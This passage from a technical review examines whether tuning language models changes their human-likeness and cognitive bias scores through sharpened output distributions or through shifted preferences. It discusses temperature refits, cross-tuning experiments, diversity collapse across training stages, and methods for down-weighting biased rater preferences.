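In the main comparison, both models read the plain transcript. When Binz and colleagues put the transcripts into the tuned models' own chat templates, the fit became worse, especially in Qwen3, so the lack of a familiar format does not explain the result. The templates may have worsened the fit by reducing randomness, since Yun and colleagues found that templates make tuned models' answers less varied.

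*CogBench* (Coda-Forno, Binz and colleagues, 2024), an earlier study by some of the same researchers, was more favourable to tuning. It tested 35 models and concluded that RLHF made their behaviour more like people's. However, it used ten summary measures from seven experiments instead of the probability of each response. A model can come close to people's average behaviour and still have a poor NLL because it is too confident in each choice.

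### The argument against determinism

Binz and colleagues considered whether tuned models fit people less well simply because their output is more deterministic. Their argument against this has four steps:

1. If tuning only made a model more deterministic, its most probable answer to each question would stay the same.
2. Accuracy depends only on the most probable answer, so the tuned model would predict people's choices at least as accurately as the base model.
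3. On the part of Psych-201 that consists of choices between fixed options, tuned models were consistently less accurate than their base models.
4. Greater determinism is therefore not the only cause of the worse fit.

The first step is correct for single-token answers even if tuning sharpened the answer distributions for some questions much more than for others. The argument therefore rules out more explanations than a single shared temperature. *3, 7, 14, 17, 42* provides independent evidence that top answers change. Ansari found in that study that the number a tuned model settles on can't be predicted from its base model.

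The first step can fail for longer answers, because sharpening can change which opening or which complete answer is most probable. Psych-201 contains responses of several tokens, and Binz and colleagues add up the log-probabilities of the tokens in each. The problem should be smaller for the fixed choices, where a response may be just the letter of the key a participant pressed.

The second step depends on how the researchers scored accuracy. Binz and colleagues do not define accuracy, but they refer to the unchanged mode of the distribution, which implies that they scored the model's most likely answer. If they had sampled answers instead, sharpening alone could have lowered the score. Suppose 60% of people choose A and a model gives A a probability of 45%. A sampled answer matches a randomly chosen person's answer 49% of the time. If sharpening reduces the probability of A to 10%, the match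 rate falls to 42%.

Assuming accuracy was based on each model's top answer, the argument rules out sharpening as the only cause, but sharpening may still cause most of the difference in NLL. In a hypothetical set of ten questions, 70% of people choose A on each. The base model gives A 70% every time, so its accuracy is 70% and its NLL is 0.61. The tuned model gives A 95% on nine questions and 5% on the tenth, so its accuracy is 66% and its NLL is 1.05. Raising its temperature to about 4.4 reduces the NLL to 0.64, the lowest value that any single temperature can give. Overconfidence therefore accounts for 0.41 of the 0.44-nat gap, or 93%, and the reversed answer accounts for the other 0.03.

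Binz and colleagues did not refit the temperature, so nobody knows how much of the gap they found between models comes from temperature. For one-token responses, a researcher could easily use the saved probabilities to fit one temperature per model on some participants' choices, then compare the models' NLL on the other participants' choices.

The nearest existing result comes from school and language exams. Säuberli, Frassinelli and Plank (2025), in *Do LLMs Give Psychometrically Plausible Responses in Educational Assessments?*, studied 1,053 multiple-choice questions on reading, history and economics with known distributions of students' answers. For each model and each group of questions, they chose the temperature that brought the model's probabilities closest to the students'. Their main results cover 18 tuned models, but they also tried base models and mention, without giving figures,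 that the tuned ones tended to do slightly better. This suggests that the advantage of base models can disappear once every model has its best temperature, although exam questions have correct answers, which tuned models may be better at finding.

Adjusting the temperature left considerable error even there. Säuberli and colleagues compared the models with a baseline that gave the correct answer the same probability on every question in a group and divided the rest equally among the wrong answers. Only a few very large models beat it, and only on one group of questions. The models could not predict which wrong answers students would tend to choose, and changing the temperature cannot change how a model ranks those answers.

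A researcher could also set both models' temperatures to match people instead of each other. *Model-Behavior Alignment under Flexible Evaluation* (2025) does this for models that predict which of three objects people will pick as the odd one out. Because people disagree, even a perfect model could predict only about 68% of their choices. The researchers set each model's temperature so that the average probability of its top choice equalled that figure. Doing the same for a base and a tuned model would make both about as consistent as people, and the researcher would not have to choose one of them as the standard.

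A gap that remained after a refit could still have more than one cause. Tuning may have changed the model's preferences, for instance towards correct answers that people often miss. Binz and colleagues favour this explanation for reasoning tasks, which, along with language tasks, showed the largest gaps. They suggest that base models reproduce human mental shortcuts and that tuning overwrites them. But tuning may also have made the predictions worse without shifting them in a particular direction. Counting the reversed choices in each direction, as in the cruder check described earlier, would help distinguish these explanations.

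Further training can also improve the fit. Binz and colleagues tested Centaur, a model fine-tuned on human choices from an earlier, smaller version of the data set. On tasks outside its training data, it fitted people better than before fine-tuning, with an average d of 0.28. Training on people's choices also teaches a model how inconsistent people are, so part of this improvement may come from a better temperature.

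### Strategic games and lotteries

Shapira and colleagues found a similar advantage for base models in games, though it reversed in some settings. They compared 120 pairs of base and tuned models on 10,050 decisions people made in multi-round games. In the bargaining game, two players take turns proposing how to split a sum of money. In the persuasion game, a buyer decides up to 20 times whether to trust a seller's message, and in the negotiation game, a buyer and a seller haggle over a price. The remaining games were ten-round versions of two matrix games, the Prisoner's Dilemma and the Battle of the Sexes. Participants played against language models or strategies taken from one, but did not know this for certain.

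For each decision, the researchers rescaled each model's probabilities for the permitted moves to sum to 1. They then computed the Pearson correlation between the model's probability of accepting, buying or cooperating and what people did. The model with the higher correlation won the comparison.

| Setting | Base model wins | Tuned model wins |
|---|---|---|
| Bargaining | 75 | 4 |
| Persuasion | 32 | 4 |
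| Negotiation | 25 | 1 |
| Repeated matrix games | 81 | 13 |
| All games with several rounds | 213 | 22 |
| Matrix games played once | 14 | 57 |
| Choices between two lotteries | 28 | 62 |

In these comparisons, the base models received plain text and the tuned models received their chat templates. Base models won the comparisons on multi-round games by 9.7 to 1. The ratio was 5.0 to 1 when both models received the same plain text and 5.3 to 1 when both received the tuned model's template. Format affects how often the base models win, but they win most comparisons with all three setups.

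The filters similarly made the result look more one-sided, but they didn't create it. Shapira and colleagues required an answer mass of at least 80% and left out pairs in which both models had correlations below 0.3, since neither was then predicting people well. This left 235 of the 480 possible comparisons. Without any filter, the base models still won 380 to 100, or 3.8 to 1.

They also tried 14 prompts. Ten produced enough usable data, and with those the base models won 959 of 1,003 comparisons in bargaining and negotiation. Those ten told the model, for example, to be selfish, to value fairness or to predict what a participant had decided. The other four left too few usable pairs. Three of them had looser endings, such as "Answer:", that sharply reduce the base models' answer mass, and the fourth removed the dialogue between the players. The advantage therefore holds across different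 instructions, but only in a format that almost forces the model to name a decision.

### A shift towards normative answers

Shapira and colleagues argue that tuning moves models towards the behaviour that a theory of rational choice recommends. This should improve predictions where people roughly follow the theory and worsen them where people retaliate, build reputations or respond to earlier rounds. In the matrix games played once, people's choices correlated at 0.62 with the Nash equilibrium. The average correlation with the equilibrium was 0.41 for the tuned models' predictions and 0.28 for the base models'. The tuned model was closer to the equilibrium in 59 of 76 pairs.

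The round-by-round results in the longer games fit this account. In the first round, before the players have any history, tuned models won 61 to 32 in bargaining, 39 to 33 in negotiation and 30 to 23 in persuasion, although only the bargaining result is clearly more than chance. From the second round on, base models won 82 to 4 in bargaining, 56 to 1 in negotiation and 31 to 8 in persuasion.

Sharpening could in principle produce reversals like these, because it raises the Pearson correlation on some sets of questions and lowers it on others. The win counts alone cannot rule it out, and the paper and its appendices include no temperature fit or calibration analysis. But the size of some changes makes sharpening an unlikely explanation. For Llama 3.1 70B in bargaining, the correlation with people's decisions was 0.39 for the base model and −0.27 for the tuned one. With two options, sharpening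 can turn a positive correlation negative only if the base model ranks decisions in the wrong order where its probabilities are near 50% and in the right order elsewhere, as in the three-question example.

In the games with two permitted moves, computing the AUC would directly test whether tuning only sharpened the base model's probabilities by a common factor, since both models would then have the same AUC. Negotiation allows three moves, so a change in temperature could alter which decisions have the highest probability of acceptance.

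A changed preference therefore explains the bargaining results better than sharpening does, but the evidence that the change is towards normative answers is weaker than the win counts suggest. In the appendix, every model's correlation with people's choices in the one-shot matrix games lies between −0.13 and 0.16, so no pair would have passed a filter of 0.3. The paper nevertheless reports that tuned models won 57 to 14 on 71 filtered pairs. It does not explain how these figures fit together, so the result needs checking before anyone relies on it.

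Another possible explanation for the lottery results is that tuning may simply have helped weaker models understand the lotteries. The largest improvements came in models whose base versions had predicted people poorly. For Llama 3.1 8B, the correlation rose from 0.19 to 0.67. Most Qwen base models were already good at the task, and in 21 of the 32 Qwen pairs the base model had the higher correlation. Shapira and colleagues did not compare the models' lottery choices with a normative standard such as expected value, which would help to separate the two explanations.

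### Likeness to people and degree of bias

None of these measures isolates bias, because people's lottery choices reflect sensible comparisons of prizes and probabilities as well as errors such as the certainty effect. A tuned model could predict these choices better because it had acquired the certainty effect or because it had become better at working out which lottery is worth more. One correlation over 1,001 lottery problems doesn't distinguish these two explanations.

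Tuning can also make a model both more biased and less like people. Suppose people score 0.4 on a certainty test, a base model scores 0.2 and its tuned version scores 0.8. The tuned model exaggerates the human error and is further from the human score than the base model is. So the finding that tuned models fit people less well doesn't contradict the higher bias scores that Itzhak and colleagues reported.

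*Behavioral Economics of AI* (2026) separates the two questions by sorting answers into three groups. An answer is rational if it agrees with standard economic theory, human-like if it is irrational in the way most people are, and "other" if it is neither. A tuned model that gave fewer human-like answers would be less like people, but it would be more rational only if it gave rational answers instead.

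Lowering the temperature can likewise increase both bias and likeness to people up to a point, and beyond that only the bias. In the first worked case in the section on temperature, a base model chose the target 45% of the time in the neutral version and 55% in the bias-inducing one. If people choose it 31% and 69% of the time, a temperature of 0.25 makes the model match them almost exactly, with a bias score of 38 points. At a temperature of 0.1, the score is 76 points, twice the human figure, and the model predicts people's choices worse than at 0.25.

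## Experiments that change the training

Comparing a base model with its final tuned version cannot show which part of the training changed a bias score, whatever temperature is used. Researchers can find out by training models themselves and changing one thing at a time, such as the tuning data or the random seed. When developers publish a model after each stage of training, other researchers can run a weaker version of this test by comparing those models.

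### Swapping the tuning data

Itzhak and colleagues (2025) investigated why instruction tuning shifted OLMo-7B and T5-11B in opposite directions. On valid arguments, the belief score went from 0.04 to −0.32 in OLMo and from −0.03 to 0.50 in T5. OLMo's certainty score also fell, from 0.00 to −0.13, while T5's rose. Either the models or the tuning data could be responsible. OLMo's developers had used Tulu-2, a curated set of multi-turn conversations, while T5's had used Flan, which covers more than 1,000 language tasks in single question-and-answer exchanges.

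Itzhak and colleagues therefore tuned each model separately on each data set, a design they call cross-tuning. They trained each of the four combinations with three random seeds, which change the order of the examples and the starting values of the parameters being trained. To save computation, they trained only a small set of added parameters (LoRA) and cut Flan from 15 million examples to 350,000. They then scored the 12 models on 32 biases, 30 of which came from a benchmark of management decisions.

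| Model and tuning data | Belief score, valid arguments (three seeds) | Certainty score (three seeds) |
|---|---|---|
| OLMo, Tulu-2 | −0.14, −0.26, −0.20 | −0.15, −0.02, 0.16 |
| OLMo, Flan | −0.31, −0.31, −0.06 | 0.00, −0.06, −0.15 |
| T5, Flan | 0.09, 0.11, 0.11 | 0.25, −0.01, 0.11 |
| T5, Tulu-2 | 0.09, 0.10, 0.06 | −0.07, 0.12, 0.16 |

The belief score is negative in all six OLMo models and positive in all six T5 models, so its sign depends on the pretrained model and not on the tuning data. The certainty score is much less stable. With the same model and data, it ranged from −0.15 to 0.16 across seeds. A change of 0.1 between one base model and one tuned model is therefore weak evidence that the tuning data had any particular effect. The seed mattered even more for some biases. OLMo's score for status-quo bias, a preference for leaving things as they are, was −0.53, −0.44 and 0.27 after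 tuning on Tulu-2 with three different seeds, although its MMLU accuracy was 45% or 46% each time.

Itzhak and colleagues compared whole patterns of bias by treating each model's 32 scores as a point in space and measuring the distances between points. The average distance was 1.18 between models tuned from the same pretrained model and 1.33 between models tuned from different ones. The silhouette score, which is near 0 when groups overlap and 1 when they are tight and far apart, was 0.10 when models were grouped by pretrained model and 0.03 when they were grouped by tuning data. The result also held for six models that other teams had fully fine-tuned from Llama 2 7B and Mistral 7B.

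The pretrained model thus matters more than the tuning data, but a silhouette score of 0.10 means the groups still overlap heavily. When the researchers used a separate score for each scenario, grouping by tuning data also beat chance (0.03, against 0.07 for grouping by pretrained model). OLMo and T5 also have different architectures, so the difference between them may not come from their pretraining text. The retrained T5 models' belief scores were about 0.1, far below the original Flan-T5's 0.50, so retraining with less compute reproduced the direction of the change but not its size.

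### Whether sharpening would produce the same groups

If tuning only sharpened the base model's output distribution, tuned models would group by base model. Suppose one base model gives the target answer 45% of the time in the neutral version and 55% in the bias-inducing one, and another base model does the reverse. Their bias scores are 10 and −10 points. If tuning on one data set sharpens as much as a temperature of 0.5 and tuning on another as much as 0.25, the first model's scores become 20 and 38 points and the second's become −20 and −38. The choice of data set changes the size of each score but not its sign, which is set by the base model.

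However, tuning could also produce these groups by teaching the models to treat a prompt as a question, which could reveal different latent biases in OLMo and T5. Itzhak and colleagues grouped only tuned models. A more direct test would add the base models, each sampled at a matched temperature. If tuning mostly sharpened the base model's output distribution, the tuned OLMo models should lie close to the temperature-matched OLMo base model.

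Evidence from models' activations suggests that tuning combines sharpening with other changes. Gupta and colleagues found that base models' activations already contain a weak direction associated with following misleading cues. Tuning made this direction three to five times as strong, which resembles sharpening, but it also changed where the direction pointed.

Cross-tuning also provides little evidence about whether models pick up biases from raters. Flan and Tulu-2 consist of example answers, so the experiment involved instruction tuning but no preference tuning. To test for rater bias in the same way, researchers would have to start from one SFT model and vary the preference data.

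### Measuring a model after each stage

Liu (2026), in *The Alignment Tax*, followed two families of published models through their training. The Zephyr family starts from Mistral 7B and adds SFT and then DPO. The Tülu 3 family starts from Llama 3.1 8B and adds SFT, then DPO and reinforcement learning on checkable answers. Liu drew ten answers at temperature 1 to each of 200 questions from TruthfulQA, a test built around common misconceptions, and clustered the answers to each question by overlap in wording. If all ten fell into one cluster, the model had given essentially the same answer every time. For Zephyr, Liu also measured average entropy per token.

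| Model | Token entropy (nats) | Average clusters per ten answers | Questions with one cluster |
|---|---|---|---|
| Zephyr family: base | 1.175 | 9.28 | 0.0% |
| Zephyr family: SFT | 1.055 | 8.63 | 1.5% |
| Zephyr family: SFT and DPO | 0.776 | 8.01 | 4.0% |
| Tülu 3 family: base | not measured | 9.46 | 0.0% |
| Tülu 3 family: SFT | not measured | 9.02 | 0.0% |
| Tülu 3 family: finished model | not measured | 9.31 | 0.5% |

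Liu concludes that DPO, not SFT, causes answers to collapse into one. The Zephyr entropies support a larger role for DPO, since entropy fell by 0.12 nats during SFT and by 0.28 during DPO. The cluster counts do not support this, since SFT and DPO each removed about 0.6 clusters per question, and the percentages of single-cluster questions correspond to only 0, 3 and 8 questions out of 200. In the Tülu 3 family, the stages after SFT slightly increased variety, so preference tuning does not have to reduce it. Liu describes the severity of the collapse as dependent on the training recipe.

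The training data can also determine which stage removes variety. *Where does output diversity collapse in post-training?* (Karouzos, Tan and Aletras, 2026) compares two versions of Olmo 3 7B that went through SFT, DPO and reinforcement learning in the same order. The Think version learned from reasoning traces written by two teacher models, while the Instruct version's SFT data came from a wider range of sources. The paper measures variety by how much 16 answers to the same prompt differ in meaning, averaged over 15 tasks. SFT removed 62% of the base model's variety in Think and 38% in Instruct. DPO then removed a further 4% and 23%, respectively. The finished models had similar variety, at 38% and 34% of the base model's.

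The two versions are not fully independent, because the developers started Instruct's SFT from the Think model that had already lost most of its variety. Karouzos and colleagues also sampled every model at temperature 0.6, which does not make the models equally random. Even so, their results make it hard to attribute the loss of variety to SFT or DPO in general. Models trained with reinforcement learning directly from the base model, without either stage, kept 93% of the variety but solved only 50% to 61% of school mathematics problems, compared with 93% for Think.

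### Biases that appear at different stages

Measurements of bias at each training stage are equally mixed. *Deep and shallow biases in language models* (2026) tested the published stages of Olmo 3 7B. The proportion of bias it measured roughly doubled during SFT to 35.8%, then rose to 46.2% after DPO and 51.5% after reinforcement learning. Most of the growth was in bias the paper classes as shallow, while deep bias stayed near its pretrained level through the later stages. This fits the finding of Itzhak and colleagues that pretraining leaves a lasting pattern, but it also shows that later stages can add substantial bias.

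*Measuring the Assistant's Harmlessness Preferences on the User Turn* (2026) found that the tendency to favour harmless options barely changed during SFT in OLMo 3.1 32B Instruct, then jumped during DPO. In OLMo 3 32B Think, which went through the same sequence of stages, the tendency stayed near the base model's level. The preference pairs for Instruct compared chat answers, while those for Think compared a strong model's reasoning with a weak model's. The content of the preference data is therefore a more likely cause of the jump than DPO as a method. This is what we would expect if preferences transferred through the data, although the paper measured a preference for harmlessness and not a cognitive bias.

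By contrast, *Many Biases, One Circuit* (2026) found that reinforcement learning, the final stage of OLMo's training, which follows preference tuning, made the models more susceptible to misleading cues. Susceptibility rose by 0.074 in the 7B model, 0.015 in the 13B and 0.031 in the 32B. The comparison used only questions that the model answered correctly without the cue both before and after that stage. The paper measures susceptibility as a change in probability, so sharpening could account for some of the increase.

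The paper also compared two models tuned separately from Llama 3.1 8B. On matched questions, Meta's model was less susceptible to bias than the final Tülu 3 model by about 0.15, so the pretrained model alone does not determine the size of a bias.

In a single chain of models, each stage inherits the effects of the ones before it, so DPO might strengthen a bias only because SFT had already introduced it. *How Does Post-Training Shape LLM Value Preferences?* (2026) addresses this by training models along five paths: SFT alone, SFT followed by either DPO or GRPO, and SFT followed by both in either order. Every stage before the last normally uses balanced data, so the model enters the last stage with no strong preference for either of the two groups whose values the study compares.

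The same design would help in a bias study. If a model gives both answers to a question equal probability, the log-odds are zero, and sharpening leaves them at zero. Any preference that appears in the last stage must have a cause other than sharpening. But the split has to be even on each question, not just on average, because strong opposite preferences on different questions can also average out to an even split.

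### What token entropy and answer variety miss

Liu's two measures can disagree because token entropy includes uncertainty about wording. When asked what happens if you eat watermelon seeds, the tuned model Liu tested said in all ten answers that the seeds pass harmlessly through the body, but its wording varied. Its entropy per token could therefore be substantial even though it gave the same answer each time.

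Average entropy per token can also be low when a model is completely undecided about its answer. Suppose a model begins with "Yes" or "No" with equal probability, and its choice determines the next 19 tokens. The entropy is 0.69 nats at the first token and zero afterwards, so the average over all 20 tokens is only 0.035 nats.

Liu's entropy figures have two further limits. They cover only the ten most probable tokens at each step, which probably understates the base model's entropy most, because the base model spreads more probability over unlikely tokens. They were also measured on text generated by greedy decoding, so they describe each model's uncertainty along its own most probable answer rather than the answers it would give when sampled.

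The share of questions with one cluster misses most changes in how strongly a model prefers an answer. If a model gives one of two answers 70% of the time, the chance of getting that answer ten times in a row is 3%, compared with 35% if it gives that answer 90% of the time. Lowering the temperature from 1 to about 0.39 moves a model from 70% to 90%. Moderate sharpening can therefore cause a large jump in single-cluster questions, and a model's preference can also strengthen considerably before this share changes noticeably.

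The measure also depends on the length of the answers and on how the researcher compares them. On 50 questions, the tuned version of Qwen3-14B produced a single cluster 32% of the time with a limit of 40 tokens and 8% with a limit of 200. On 790 questions, the figure was 40% when Liu compared the answers by wording and 79% by meaning. Neither token entropy nor the number of clusters shows which answer the model is most likely to give, so both could stay the same while a bias reversed.

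### The temperature sweep

Liu also varied the sampling temperature of the tuned Qwen3-14B. With five answers to each of 50 questions, the share of questions whose answers all fell into one cluster dropped from 62% at a temperature of 0.3 to 38% at 1.5. With ten answers to each of 200 questions, the share was 30.0% at a temperature of 0.7 and 28.5% at 1, compared with 1.0% for the base model at 1. Liu concludes that the lack of variety comes from the distribution the model learned, not from the way it was sampled.

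Like the adjustment by West and Potts, this does not rule out the sharpening hypothesis, because a distribution that training has sharpened is also learned. If tuning had multiplied the base model's log-odds by four, sampling the tuned model at a temperature of 1.5 would still leave the log-odds 2.7 times as large as in the base model.

The Zephyr family suits a temperature-matched comparison because all three of its models are public. The Mistral base model's temperature could be set so that its entropy on sampled answers matches the DPO model's. If the base model's answers then formed a single cluster on 4% of questions, sharpening would be enough to explain Liu's result for DPO.

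### Setting sharpness during training

Researchers can also control sharpness directly while they train a model. Omura, Fujita and Kataoka (2025), in *Entropy Controllable Direct Preference Optimization*, change the penalty in the DPO objective. The usual KL divergence equals a cross-entropy, which measures how improbable the tuned model's answers are under the starting model, minus the entropy of the tuned model. They multiply the entropy by a number α. A value below 1 gives the model less credit for staying random. The best solution then gives each answer y a probability proportional to

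p_start(y)^(1/α) × exp(r(y)/(αβ))

which, for two answers, means

tuned log-odds = (starting log-odds + (difference in reward)/β) / α

With α = 1, this is the ordinary DPO solution. Any other α divides that solution's entire log-odds by α, as sampling at temperature α would, but it acts on whole answers instead of single tokens. If ordinary DPO would give an answer a 70% probability against one alternative, α = 0.8 gives it 74%.

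Omura and colleagues tested the method on the SFT model from the Zephyr family with Zephyr's own preference data. Lowering α reduced entropy, as intended. At a sampling temperature of 1, entropy was 1.72 for α = 1.2, 1.32 for ordinary DPO and 0.98 for α = 0.8. At α = 0.9, the model solved 28.8% of school mathematics problems, compared with 26.4% for ordinary DPO, although the scores varied by about 2 points between training runs.

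The trained models behaved somewhat differently from ordinary DPO at a lower temperature. When the researchers drew many attempts at each mathematics problem, the model with α = 0.8 sampled at temperature 1 solved more problems than the ordinary model did at any temperature they tried. This could be because sharpening whole answers differs from sharpening tokens, or because training stopped short of the best solution. Using single-token answers would rule out the first explanation.

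Training on people's answers also changes how varied a model is. *Fine-Tuning Fixes Mode Collapse and Over-Dispersion in LLMs* measures variety by the probability that two independent answers to the same question match, and divides the model's probability by the human one. A ratio of 1 means the model is as varied as people, and a higher ratio means it is less varied. On three opinion surveys, three of four tuned models started with median ratios between 1.6 and 2.9. After fine-tuning on about 3,000 examples of people's answers, all four models were within 10% of 1 on every survey. On programming tasks, two models started more varied than people and two less varied, and fine-tuning moved all four towards the human level.

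Training on small amounts of data could have the opposite effect. Qwen3.5-2B, which began closest to the human level, rose to a ratio of 2.2 on one survey early in training before it recovered. An SFT stage can therefore sharpen or flatten a model depending on how long it runs, even with the same kind of data.

The method is less useful for isolating sharpness, because people's answers reflect what they prefer as well as how much their choices vary. A model trained on people's choices between gambles would learn both their inconsistency and their certainty effect.

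### Giving less weight to biased preferences

Other researchers have tried to remove the raters' biases from preference data. A reward model usually assumes that a rater prefers answer A to answer B with probability

1 / (1 + exp(−w × (r_A − r_B)))

where r_A and r_B are the rewards and w describes how reliably raters choose the better answer. Normally w is the same for every comparison. Horter, Markham and colleagues (2026), in *Mitigating Cognitive Bias in RLHF by Altering Rationality*, give each comparison its own value:

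w = 1 / (1 + exp(−k × (θ − D)))

Here D is another language model's estimate of the probability that a cognitive bias influenced the rater's choice, θ is a threshold, and k sets how sharply the weight falls near θ. In the main experiment, θ was 0.4 and k was 30. A comparison with D = 0.2 then has a weight of 0.9975, and one with D = 0.6 has a weight of 0.0025, so the formula works almost like a filter.

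One experiment used 29 of the 30 management biases that Itzhak and colleagues had tested. Each question offered a correct answer and a biased one. The researchers simulated biased raters instead of using human ones. They included every training question four times and marked the biased answer as preferred in three of the copies. They trained a reward model on these labels and used it to tune a Mistral 7B base model with GRPO.

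On 2,900 new questions, the base model answered correctly 42.4% of the time. The figure was 1.8% after tuning with a weight of 1 for every comparison, and 67.6% after tuning with the variable weights.

Sharpening cannot explain both results, because both models came from the same base model and sharpening would have preserved that model's most likely answer to every question. A model gives its most likely answer at least half the time, so one that answers correctly 1.8% of the time can have the correct answer as its most likely one on at most 3.6% of the questions. For the model that answers correctly 67.6% of the time, that share must be at least 35%.

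The experiment shows that biased preference labels can change which answers a model favours, so rater-bias transfer is possible. Training also amplified the bias, since the model almost always chose the biased answer although only 75% of the labels favoured it. But real preference data mostly compare answers to ordinary requests, and nobody knows how often real raters' choices reflect a particular bias. The experiment therefore doesn't show that the transfer happened in any published model.

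The weights can also alter sharpness. If the reward model fits the four comparisons perfectly with all weights at 1, the biased answer's reward is higher by ln 3, or 1.1. With all weights at 0.5, it is higher by 2.2, because less reliable raters produce the same majority only if the difference in reward is larger. A uniform change in the weights changes the strength of the preference but not its direction. If the three biased comparisons have a weight of 0.0025 and the other has 0.9975, the preference reverses, and the correct answer's reward is higher by about 5.6, five times the difference with all weights at 1.

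Real training stops before the fit is this perfect, but the calculation agrees with the controls that Horter and colleagues ran. Neither random weights nor fixed weights of 0.1, 0.5 and 0.9 did better than a weight of 1. In a smaller experiment, they tried weights that depended on how likely the question was to provoke a bias but not on which answer the rater had chosen. Accuracy was 9.4%, about the same as the 9.9% with fixed weights.

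The method works only where the judging model can recognize the bias. Accuracy rose by more than 80 points compared with fixed weights for all 21 biases on which the judge was right more than 85% of the time, and by at most 1 point for the four on which it was right less than 55% of the time. The researchers also used 20 labelled examples per bias to find where the judge was systematically wrong, and reversed its verdicts for those biases. So the method needs some outside knowledge of which answer is biased. This limits a company cleaning up its preference data more than a bias study, whose designers already know which answer is biased.

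### Varying sharpness and rater bias separately

No published study appears to have varied both sharpness and rater bias. An experiment could do so from a single SFT model, using the entropy setting α to control sharpness and weights on the preference data to control how much of the raters' bias reaches the model. DPO uses the same formula for a rater's choice as a reward model does, so the weights could enter its loss directly.

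The penalty weight β has to change along with α, because α divides both the starting log-odds and the effect of the reward in the formula for the tuned log-odds. Lowering α alone would therefore also amplify the raters' bias. Keeping αβ constant avoids this. For example, changing α from 1 to 0.5 and β from 0.1 to 0.2 doubles the starting log-odds but leaves the effect of the reward unchanged.

Suppose the SFT model gives the target answer 45% of the time in the neutral version of a question and 55% in the bias-inducing version. Suppose also that when training passes the raters' bias on to the model, it adds 1 to the log-odds of the target answer in the bias-inducing version only.

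| Training | Neutral version | Bias-inducing version | Bias score (points) | Difference in log-odds |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| α = 1, rater bias removed | 45% | 55% | 10 | 0.4 |
| α = 0.5, rater bias removed | 40% | 60% | 20 | 0.8 |
| α = 1, rater bias kept | 45% | 77% | 32 | 1.4 |
| α = 0.5, rater bias kept | 40% | 80% | 40 | 1.8 |

On the log-odds scale, sharpening adds 0.4 and rater bias adds 1.0, whether or not the other is present. Their effects on the bias score are not additive. If β had stayed at 0.1 when α was halved, the last score would have been 52 points, and the researcher would have overestimated the effect of sharpening.

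Each version would need several seeds, because scores varied so much between runs in Itzhak and colleagues' study. The experiment would also test the temperature-matched control, because the researcher would know what had caused each change. Lowering the SFT model's temperature to 0.5 should reproduce the 20 points in the second row. No change in temperature should reproduce the third row, where the target's probability rises in the bias-inducing version and stays at 45% in the neutral one.
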